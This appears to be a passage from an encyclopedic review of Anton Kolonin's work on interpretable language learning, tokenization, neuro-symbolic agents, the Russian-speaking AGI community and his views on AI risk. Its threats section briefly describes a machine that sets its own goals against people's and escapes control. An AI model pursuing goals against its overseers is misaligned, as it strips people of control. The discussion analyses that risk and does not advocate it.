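The team got better results on small texts with a limited vocabulary than on literature, which suggested teaching a program the way one teaches a child. In *Controlled Language and Baby Turing Test for General Conversational Intelligence*, Kolonin (2020) took up a 1985 proposal by the linguist Barbara Partee. To pass Alan Turing's original test, a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. To pass Partee's "baby" version, it has to start with no language and learn whichever one the people around it speak, with no more explicit instruction than a child gets.

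Kolonin set out an order of learning in which the program starts with simple nouns and pronouns, then moves on to verbs without an object ("the dog sleeps"), verbs with one ("the dog sees a cat"), adjectives and so on. The vocabulary, grammar and amount of training text grow together.

The developers measure the program's progress with scripted conversations. Each script first checks that the program lacks a skill, then teaches it, then checks that the program has it. In Kolonin's example, the tester asks for the first name of someone called Turing, and the program has no answer. The tester explains that a person has a first and a last name, enters Alan Turing and asks again, and the program replies correctly. It cannot answer a question about Turing's birth date until the tester adds that property and the date. After every change to the software, the developers rerun all the older scripts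 to check that new skills have not erased old ones. By 2020 Aigents had about 6,000 lines of such dialogue.

This is a sensible way to develop software, and the initial check for ignorance stops developers from counting a built-in answer as learning. But it is much easier than Partee's test. The conversations use the artificial language of Aigents, whose grammar the program has from the start, so in the example it learns only new facts and categories. Kolonin also explained that the developers write the script first and then change the program until it passes. A pass therefore reflects the programmers' work as well as the program's learning, and there is no overall score for comparing systems.

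### Finding words without a dictionary

A learner with no prior knowledge of a language also has to learn what its words are. Most language software uses fixed rules and word lists to split text, a step called tokenization. Kolonin and Vignav Ramesh looked for a way to tokenize text from raw characters.

Their method uses "transition freedom", the number of different characters that can follow or precede a given character or group of characters. In English, "u" nearly always follows "q", so "q" has little freedom, whereas almost any letter can follow a space. A sharp rise in freedom therefore suggests a boundary. The program counts all transitions in a training text, drops the rare ones and marks a boundary wherever a chosen measure of freedom passes a threshold. For English and Russian, the best measure was the difference between a character's freedom and the average for the passage. For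 Chinese, it was a sharp local peak in freedom, calculated on pairs of characters.

Kolonin and Ramesh used English and Russian literature and Chinese news as training data. They tested on 100 short passages about personal finance in all three languages, and also tested on the English and Russian with the spaces removed. The baseline looked words up in a ready-made dictionary.

| Text | Transition freedom (F1) | Dictionary look-up (F1) |
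|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Russian | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| English without spaces | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Russian without spaces | 0.26 | 0.72 |

A perfect score in the first two rows means only that the method discovered the role of spaces and punctuation marks, because the answer key for English and Russian came from a program that cuts text at spaces and detaches punctuation. This is still a real result, since the method had no prior information about either, but the last two rows show that it could not find most words without them. Chinese, which has no spaces, falls in between. The Chinese errors may matter less than the score suggests, since 92% of the units the method found were in a Chinese dictionary, against 94% for a standard tokenizer.

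More training text did not necessarily help. The best English result came from the smallest collection, about 6 megabytes, while a mix of larger ones scored slightly lower.

The method was also not fully unsupervised, because Kolonin and Ramesh chose the measure and the thresholds by trying many combinations and comparing the results with the answer key. Someone studying an unknown language would have no key. Kolonin (2023), in *Self-tuning hyper-parameters for unsupervised cross-lingual tokenization*, tested three substitutes that need only the text:

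- compression: good words should allow a shorter description of the text
- anti-entropy: 1 − H / log₂ L, where H is the entropy of the split text and L the number of different words, which is 0 when all words are equally common and rises as some dominate
- agreement: models trained on two halves of the text should split a test passage in the same places

Compression is the easiest to work out by hand. Take the 18 letters "thecatthedogthecat". Split into "the", "cat" and "dog", they make six words, plus nine letters to list the three words in a dictionary, a total of 15. Split into single letters, they make 18 units plus eight dictionary letters, or 26. Left whole, they make one unit plus 18 letters, or 19. The correct split is the shortest. (The paper's formula divides this total by the original length, so a lower number should be better, but Kolonin treats higher values as better and presumably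 reversed the scale.)

Kolonin then calculated how closely each substitute correlated with the true F1 score across all the settings, using a test set of 1,000 lines. A correlation of 1 would mean that the substitute could fully replace the answer key.

| Substitute | English | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Anti-entropy | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Agreement | 0.95 | 0.79 | −0.09 |
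| Compression plus anti-entropy | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Agreement is the best guide for English but useless for Chinese, where two models can evidently agree on the wrong boundaries. Anti-entropy does well in all three languages, so it would be the safest choice for an unfamiliar one. Kolonin hopes to apply the method to dead languages and to languages with few written records, but the experiments don't establish that it would work for them, because all three test languages have huge written records. The training texts also differed so much in size and subject that some of the differences between languages may come from the texts. In *Evolution of Efficient Symbolic Communication Codes* (Kolonin, 2023), he later interpreted the measures as pressures that shaped human languages and extended the experiments to splitting English words into smaller parts.

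### Learning a ball-and-racket game

Kolonin saw text segmentation as one case of a broader problem, because an agent acting in the world also has to divide a stream of events into meaningful sequences. His slides *On Cognitive Architectures for Interpretable Strong/General AI* (Kolonin, 2021) describe an experiment with one-player ping-pong. At each step the agent could move its racket left or right or keep it still, and the game made it "happy" or "sad" depending on how play went.

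The agent perceived the game in one of two ways. The readable version, which Kolonin calls "functional", gave it statements such as "ball at the top", "ball on the left" and "racket on the left". The unreadable version, which he calls "discrete", gave it only the row and column numbers of the lit pixels, without indicating which was the ball.

The agent logged what it perceived and did, and kept sequences of moves that had ended well. In a familiar situation, it could repeat the move that had worked. For example, a record might show the ball at the top left, the racket on the left and a move to the right. The agent learned better when it could match situations that were similar but not identical, and when it avoided moves that had led to a bad outcome.

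Kolonin also tried replacing the stored sequences with "global feedback", in which the agent credits every combination of situation and action that led up to a reward. This was much faster but slightly less accurate. Using the same method for punishment made accuracy much worse and sometimes prevented learning, perhaps because the agent also penalized the good moves that came before a bad final one. Delaying the reward reduced accuracy by about 10–15%.

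The agent learned about equally fast from the readable and unreadable inputs, but it responded much faster and used less energy with the readable ones. So readability did not reduce accuracy in this game. However, Kolonin supplied the readable description himself. On such a small board, two pixel positions also contain nearly the same information as the coordinates of the ball and racket. With a photograph or a page of text, finding the right description is most of the work, and Kolonin calls the step from unreadable to readable inputs "a challenge" in his slides.

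He proposed neuro-symbolic systems as the solution, in which neural networks handle raw input and explicit rules handle reasoning. His slides show how rules and networks could be converted into each other. One rule might be that anything that has hooves and a tail and is either brown or black and white is a horse. In a network, "hooves and tail" becomes a unit that gives each feature a weight of 0.5, so that it needs both to reach 1, while "or" gives each option a weight of 1. Reading the weights back as a rule would explain the network, and writing a rule as weights would teach it something without new examples. This works well for weights chosen by hand, but trained networks rarely have weights this simple.

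### Sentiment and distorted thinking

Kolonin's recent language work has narrower goals. Novosibirsk State University lists a January 2025 article by Hou and Kolonin, *Interpretable Sentiment Analysis and Text Segmentation for Chinese Language*. Sentiment analysis classifies text as positive or negative in attitude, and an interpretable system can show which words led to its result. In Chinese, the system must first divide the text into words, which connects the article to the tokenization research. A system that split 不好 ("not good") in two and looked up only 好 ("good") would get the attitude backwards.

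Two other papers deal with cognitive distortions, such as the catastrophizing that Saxena and Kolonin measured in Bitcoin posts. Psychotherapists look for these distortions in what patients say. Anna Arinicheva spoke on detecting them at the August 2024 workshop that Kolonin hosted, and she and Kolonin published *Diagnosis of Cognitive Distortions in Public, Group, and Personal Text Communications* in 2025. In a 2026 paper, Bobo and Kolonin try unsupervised learning on patients' narratives, which could be useful because privacy makes labelled examples hard to collect. The university's list gives no accuracy figures for any of the three papers.

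Readable models suit these tasks. A therapist who sees that the software flagged "I always ruin everything" can judge whether the phrase was a distortion, a joke or a quotation. Lists of phrases are also easy to correct, but they tend to miss distortions that people express in unusual words.

### Readable models and large language models

Large language models have overtaken the grammar project as a route to general language ability. They also learn from raw text, and they converse, translate and write software without an explicit grammar. None of the experiments described here came close to that, and their best scores are now mainly of historical interest. The remaining argument is about what people can do with a model once they have it.

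Kolonin calls his alternative "interpretable natural language processing". Aigents defined it for a 2021 workshop as learning, understanding and producing language in a transparent way. Kolonin distinguishes this from adding explanations to an opaque system afterwards. According to one of his slides, a user who wants a neural network to correct a mistake has to provide more training data. With a grammar, the user could delete the faulty rule.

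Mihai Surdeanu, a language researcher at the University of Arizona, independently made a similar argument. Surdeanu (2020) warned in *Our Quest for Interpretable Natural Language Processing* that an explanation produced after the fact may be only approximate, and that even a correct one does not let anyone repair the original model. Converting the whole model into a readable form would solve both problems but may somewhat reduce performance.

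Explanations of opaque models have improved since then. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues train one module to describe a language model's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably kept much of the information. This weakens the claim that large models must remain black boxes, but describing a faulty process doesn't fix it.

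Readable models can still be too large for anyone to read in full. The word-finding models of 2022 contained between 12 million and 250 million counts, though each count is easy to understand, and even the hand-written English Link Grammar dictionary has about 8,000 rules. But Kolonin and Ramesh built each word-finding model on a 2018 laptop in 1 to 11 hours. A limited model that staff can run and correct themselves may be more useful than a far more capable one for a language with few speakers, or for a clinic that can't send patients' words to an outside company.

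## The Russian-speaking AGI community and views on AI risk

Kolonin has also argued for readable models outside academic journals, both to an online community of Russian-speaking AGI developers and to readers of the Russian International Affairs Council, which has published his articles on AI since 2018.

### The agirussia groups

The community has Telegram and Facebook groups, both with the address "agirussia", and a Google group called "AGI in Russian". According to *AGI groups and workshops in Russian*, a 2020 Aigents post, the first two had existed for several years. Their members discuss how to build AGI, whether anyone can, and what ethical, legal and existential problems it would bring.

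In 2020 the community began holding online seminars every Thursday evening, Moscow time. A speaker typically talked for an hour to an hour and a half, followed by up to an hour of discussion. Whoever proposed a seminar usually found the moderator and handled the technical setup, so the series needed little central organisation. The recordings went to the YouTube channel of the Siberian School of Artificial Intelligence.

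The post does not name a founder or give the number of members. Kolonin was at least a public contact for the groups, since his February 2020 slides end with their Telegram and Facebook addresses beside his own details. Telegram numbers a group's messages in order, and a poll in the Telegram group from the spring of 2023 is number 57,961, which suggests the group was busy.

On 17 September 2020 Kolonin moderated a joint seminar with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on whether AGI research needed a new methodology. Albert Efimov of Sberbank spoke on what should follow the Turing test in robotics. Andrey Chertok, Dmitry Salikhov and Tatiana Shavrina, also of Sberbank, discussed how to measure progress towards AGI. Sergey Markov, from the bank's devices company, discussed an article on how to tell whether AGI is one "Manhattan Project" away, meaning that a single huge, well-funded effort would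 be enough to build it.

The seminars were still weekly in late 2022, and in October 2024 Kolonin described them as regular. His role in the groups since then is unclear.

In August 2024 he used the Google group to invite members to a workshop on interpretable language processing, which he hosted at that year's AGI conference. In the invitation, Kolonin described nearly all language software as built on hard-coded rules, which was badly out of date by then. The programme was more current. It included Kolonin's overview, Arinicheva's talk on cognitive distortions, and a talk by Ivan Bondarenko on transferring expert knowledge into a neural network. Victor Nosko presented a detector for false statements by language models that look up documents before answering.

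### Brain principles programming

Sberbank and Novosibirsk collaborated on research as well as seminars. In 2022 a joint team from the bank's neuroscience laboratory and Novosibirsk State University presented a design for decision-making software modelled on how the brain works. dblp lists two conference papers. Vityaev, Kolonin, Kurpatov and Artem Molchanov wrote *Brain Principles Programming* for the AGI conference. Kolonin, Kurpatov, Molchanov and Gennadiy Averyanov wrote *Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making Based on Brain Principles Programming* for a conference on biologically inspired architectures. A Russian version of the second paper followed in 2023.

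Kolonin later described the work as a combination of four methods:

- probabilistic logical inference, which draws conclusions from rules that hold only some of the time
- probabilistic formal concepts, which sort objects and their attributes into categories using imprecise data
- a task-driven approach, in which developers specify the goals and the operating environment
- the theory of functional systems, by the Soviet physiologist Pyotr Anokhin, which explains how living things adapt their behaviour to a changing environment

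Kolonin's 2020 slides show how Vityaev turned Anokhin's theory into a procedure. An agent with a goal collects the rules that predict success in its current situation. Each rule consists of an action and perhaps some subgoals to reach along the way. The agent estimates the chance of success by multiplying the reliability of the rule by the chance of reaching each subgoal:

Prob(goal) = Prob(rule) × Prob(subgoal 1) × … × Prob(subgoal n)

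Suppose a delivery robot can take a lift or a ramp. The lift rule works 90% of the time if the robot reaches the lift (95%) and the lift is running (80%), so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.68. The ramp rule works 80% of the time and has one subgoal, reaching the ramp (90%), which gives 0.72, so the robot takes the ramp. It then compares the result with the estimate and strengthens or weakens the rule. The multiplication assumes that the subgoals succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue.

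The agent learns its rules by starting with a simple condition and adding others only if they make success more likely. If the robot arrives on 60% of its lift journeys but on 80% of those outside rush hour, the agent adds "outside rush hour" to the rule. It does not add the colour of the lift doors, because that has no effect on whether the robot arrives.

The slides cite two pieces of experimental work, a simulated roundworm that learned to move and to follow chemical signals (Demin and Vityaev, 2014) and a 2018 paper on controlling modular robots. Both predate the joint design and concern Vityaev's learning method, which is only part of it. Kolonin wrote in 2024 that the architecture had practical applications in several fields, but he gave no results, so it is hard to tell what the combination adds.

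### The road to AGI

Kolonin defines AGI, following Goertzel, Pei Wang and others, as the ability to reach complex goals in complex environments using limited resources. Under this definition, a system that needs enormous resources to solve a problem does worse than one that needs few. This partly explains why Kolonin has been more critical of neural networks than people who look only at their output.

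In *Future Goals in the AI Race* (Kolonin, 2020), he described four faults of neural networks:

- They can't explain their decisions, which matters if one refuses a loan or fires a missile at a civilian plane.
- They generalise poorly. A network trained on ordinary photographs may take a stranded whale for an elephant.
- Small changes to an image can fool them.
- New training can erase old skills, so a network that learns to recognise cows may start to miss pedestrians.

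His solution was neuro-symbolic integration, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He compared the networks to the fast, intuitive "System 1" in psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thought, and the rules to the slow, logical "System 2". People could read the rules, and experts could use them to enter knowledge directly where learning by trial and error would be too dangerous.

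In a review from late 2021, Kolonin described the largest networks as essentially fast and expensive associative memories, unable to generate new knowledge or adapt without manual tuning. He also objected to comparing a network's parameters with the brain's synapses, since biological neurons do much more than one number can represent. This criticism is fair, but it is weak evidence about what networks can achieve. Kolonin himself wrote in 2018 that building strong AI doesn't necessarily require understanding natural intelligence, just as building a rocket doesn't require understanding how a bird flies.

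Kolonin's tone changed because of ChatGPT. In *From GPT to AGI* (Kolonin, 2023), published in May 2023, he accepted that a machine had now passed the Turing test "in all earnestness", whereas an earlier winner, the 2014 chatbot Eugene Goostman, had been a large hand-written decision tree. He thought it much more realistic than a year before that machines would overtake most people in cognitive ability. But he also gave a "fundamental argument" that GPT-4 was not even a prototype of AGI, because its developers had designed it only to fit its training data and predict the next word.

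The community was divided over GPT models. In a Telegram poll that Kolonin reported, 3% considered them to be AGI already, 15% thought they were almost there, 37% saw them as a part of AGI that still lacked more important things, and 24% called them a dead end. Goertzel (2023) took a similar view to the sceptics that year in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. He traced many of the models' practical weaknesses to gaps in their basic architecture and argued that incremental improvement would not fix them.

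In *Growth Paths for the Coming Superintelligence* (2024), Kolonin gave his own list of gaps in language models. They "hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods, when their training data doesn't cover a question. They use a lot of energy, and people can't inspect the knowledge stored in them. They also don't keep learning, because what a user tells a model is lost once it no longer fits in the session's memory. He contrasted this with people, who gradually move useful experience from short-term to long-term memory.

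He pointed out that even firms committed to language models had returned to symbolic methods. Palantir, an American data analysis company, used knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things, to mark up training data, add facts to prompts and filter answers. This is a good argument that the two approaches complement each other. But Kolonin acknowledged that people still built these graphs by hand. He hoped that work like his experiments in finding words without a dictionary would help automate this, but those experiments were far from extracting reliable facts.

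He also anticipated the objection to his analogy with Kahneman that if logical thought is slow and effortful, symbolic AI should need a lot of resources too. Kolonin answered that the brain has to run logic on top of associative machinery, much as language models do when they reason in "chains of thought", whereas a computer can run logic directly. His answer holds for applying a rule to clean data, but less well for deciding which of a million rules applies to a messy situation, where neural networks have done far better.

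Some of these criticisms were overstated or are now out of date. The claim that training a model on a large new dataset meant starting from scratch was already too strong in 2024, when developers could fine-tune a finished model at a small fraction of the original cost. By late 2026, language models have proved new mathematical theorems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that large networks can't generate new knowledge. They also act as agents that plan, write code and check results over many steps, so Kolonin's 2023 description of chatbots as purely "reactive" no longer fits the best systems. His point about inspection remains stronger, because nobody can yet read and verify everything that a large model has learned.

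### Threats from AI

Kolonin's fullest account of the dangers is a chapter he wrote alone in the 2018 working paper by Карелов and colleagues. Nearly the same text is available in English as the Russian International Affairs Council's *Artificial Intelligence*. Both versions describe six threats:

1. Lethal autonomous weapons, such as assassin drones that someone could make on a 3D printer. These don't need general intelligence.
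2. An enemy state with weapons that react faster and predict better.
3. An arms race between several such states.
4. A machine that sets its own goals, which may conflict with people's. It could be an industrial or household system as easily as a weapon.
5. A minority that controls production through automation and shuts out most of the population.
6. Worldwide networks that process data and make decisions so fast, and on such a scale, that they have social effects nobody can predict.

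The fourth threat is loss of control. Kolonin thought that such a machine would be more likely than people to reach its goals, because it would be faster and handle more information. He also thought that humanity had not grasped the scale of the problem. In a chapter of the same working paper, Sheftelovich instead sees the main danger in people giving a powerful system the wrong goal. A ban on machines that choose their own goals would not help if a machine faithfully pursued a badly chosen human goal.

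In 2023 Kolonin reported that a recent community seminar had identified goal-setting as the key ingredient missing from language models, and he agreed that fully proactive behaviour would need it. Adding goal-setting would therefore bring AI closer to AGI, but he had earlier called that step a threat. He ended the discussion by asking how much goal-setting people can safely delegate, and within what limits, but he did not answer.

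He has nonetheless treated strong AI as inevitable and, in the very long run, desirable. In 2018 he argued that it continues the evolution from molecules to cells, nervous systems and language. He wrote that only non-biological forms could outlive the Solar System and preserve the "information code" of our civilisation. He called this a rescue for humankind, though machines could preserve the code even if no people survived. The end of the Solar System is also billions of years away, so it is not a reason to build AGI soon.

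By 2023 Kolonin was writing more about misuse. He expected criminals to fake relatives' voices and faces in calls to talk people into sending money. He thought governments and marketers could mass-produce realistic propaganda, and that chatbot companies might hide advertising in the answers because they can't easily show a separate list of advertisements. He also worried that people would lose the habit of thinking, just as operators of automated plants lose the skill to run them by hand in an emergency. He recommended deliberate mental exercise as a remedy, comparing it to jogging for people with desk jobs.

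Writing about the concentration of power in 2021, Kolonin said that a handful of American and Chinese corporations had divided up most of the world's digitally active population. He thought their ability to manipulate people would grow with their AI, since they aimed to maximise profit and keep existing elites in power. He saw OpenAI's move from open to closed code, and its growing financial dependence on Microsoft, as a symptom of this.

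### Remedies and Russia's position

In 2018 Kolonin proposed an enforced international ban on lethal autonomous weapons and state funding for explainable AI and for research on how machines set goals. He also proposed wider access to AI through education and open-source code, and intergovernmental rules on openness that would let international bodies, national agencies and private individuals audit algorithms. He gave Aigents, his own project, as an example of wider access and SingularityNET, where he worked, as an example of openness. Readers may want to discount these examples somewhat because of his ties to both, but the proposals don't depend on them.

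Open access is a sensible answer to concentrated power, but it makes misuse easier. Free code would also help the person who plans to make an assassin drone with a 3D printer. The 2018 article does not address this tension.

Kolonin recommended controlling advanced systems by programming them with values and checking their goals rather than their individual actions, which would suit machines that act too fast for anyone to approve each step. In 2021 he added that developers could build a target country's "core values" into the bottom layer of a readable knowledge graph, since ethical intuitions and laws differ between cultures. But getting a machine to interpret a value as intended is harder than writing the value down. A system that adapts to local norms would also adapt to those of a repressive government, and Kolonin did not say who should choose the values.

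He gradually lost hope in the weapons ban. In 2021 he still called on Russia, the United States and China to agree on a complete ban through the United Nations. In a review from late 2022, he described one as "almost impossible", at least until the war in Ukraine ended and states had thoroughly revised the international security system. Drones had become decisive in battle, their makers' profits were soaring, and a drone that could choose its own targets would keep working when the enemy jammed its signals. Sheftelovich had raised a more basic objection in 2018, that inspectors can see the export of a cruise missile but can't control software in the same way, and that the same algorithms have many civilian uses.

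The community was also sceptical of limits on research. In 2023, after prominent scientists and business leaders called for a pause of at least six months on systems stronger than GPT-4, the community's Telegram news channel ran a poll on a ban. The most popular answer, at 30%, was that bans wouldn't help, and 24% thought that AI needed no bans at all. Among the reasons for a ban, cybercrime and AI-based cyberwar got 8% and "robots will kill us all" got 4%. People could evidently choose several answers, since the shares add up to 115%. Kolonin did not give the number of votes, and one would not expect much support on a channel for AGI developers for a ban on their work. He reported the result without clearly taking a side on the pause.

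In a 2021 article, Kolonin wrote that Russia could not hope for global leadership while it lagged so far behind in very large neural networks, and that it needed its own software, computing equipment and training data. A year later he cited a Russian AI almanac that ranked the country between 17th and 22nd in the world for publications and patents, far behind China and the United States. He warned that without "extraordinary measures", sanctions and broken scientific ties could make the gap irreversible.

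Kolonin saw an opportunity in interpretable and neuro-symbolic AI, where he thought Russian mathematicians still led. As evidence, he cited a Novosibirsk group's prize for the best cognitive architecture at the 2020 AGI conference. A prize at a specialised conference is evidence of good research, but it is little evidence of whether the approach can compete with large networks in practice. He acknowledged that the field was roughly where deep learning had been 10 to 15 years earlier.

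By 2024 he had a stronger practical argument, that companies, public bodies and citizens should be able to run AI at least on a server in their own country, so that a political dispute can't cut them off. He argued that cheaper symbolic methods could make this possible. But an organisation with the hardware can also get this independence by running a language model whose developer has published the trained network.

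These national aims are in some tension with the rest of his advice. Kolonin listed an arms race as a danger to the whole world, yet he urged Russia to catch up, partly because states that fall behind will be weaker. Both claims can be true, since each state may have good reason to join a race that makes all of them less safe. In 2022 he concluded that making AI more humane would have to wait for a "radical stabilization of the international situation", which leaves developers and governments little to do about it until then.
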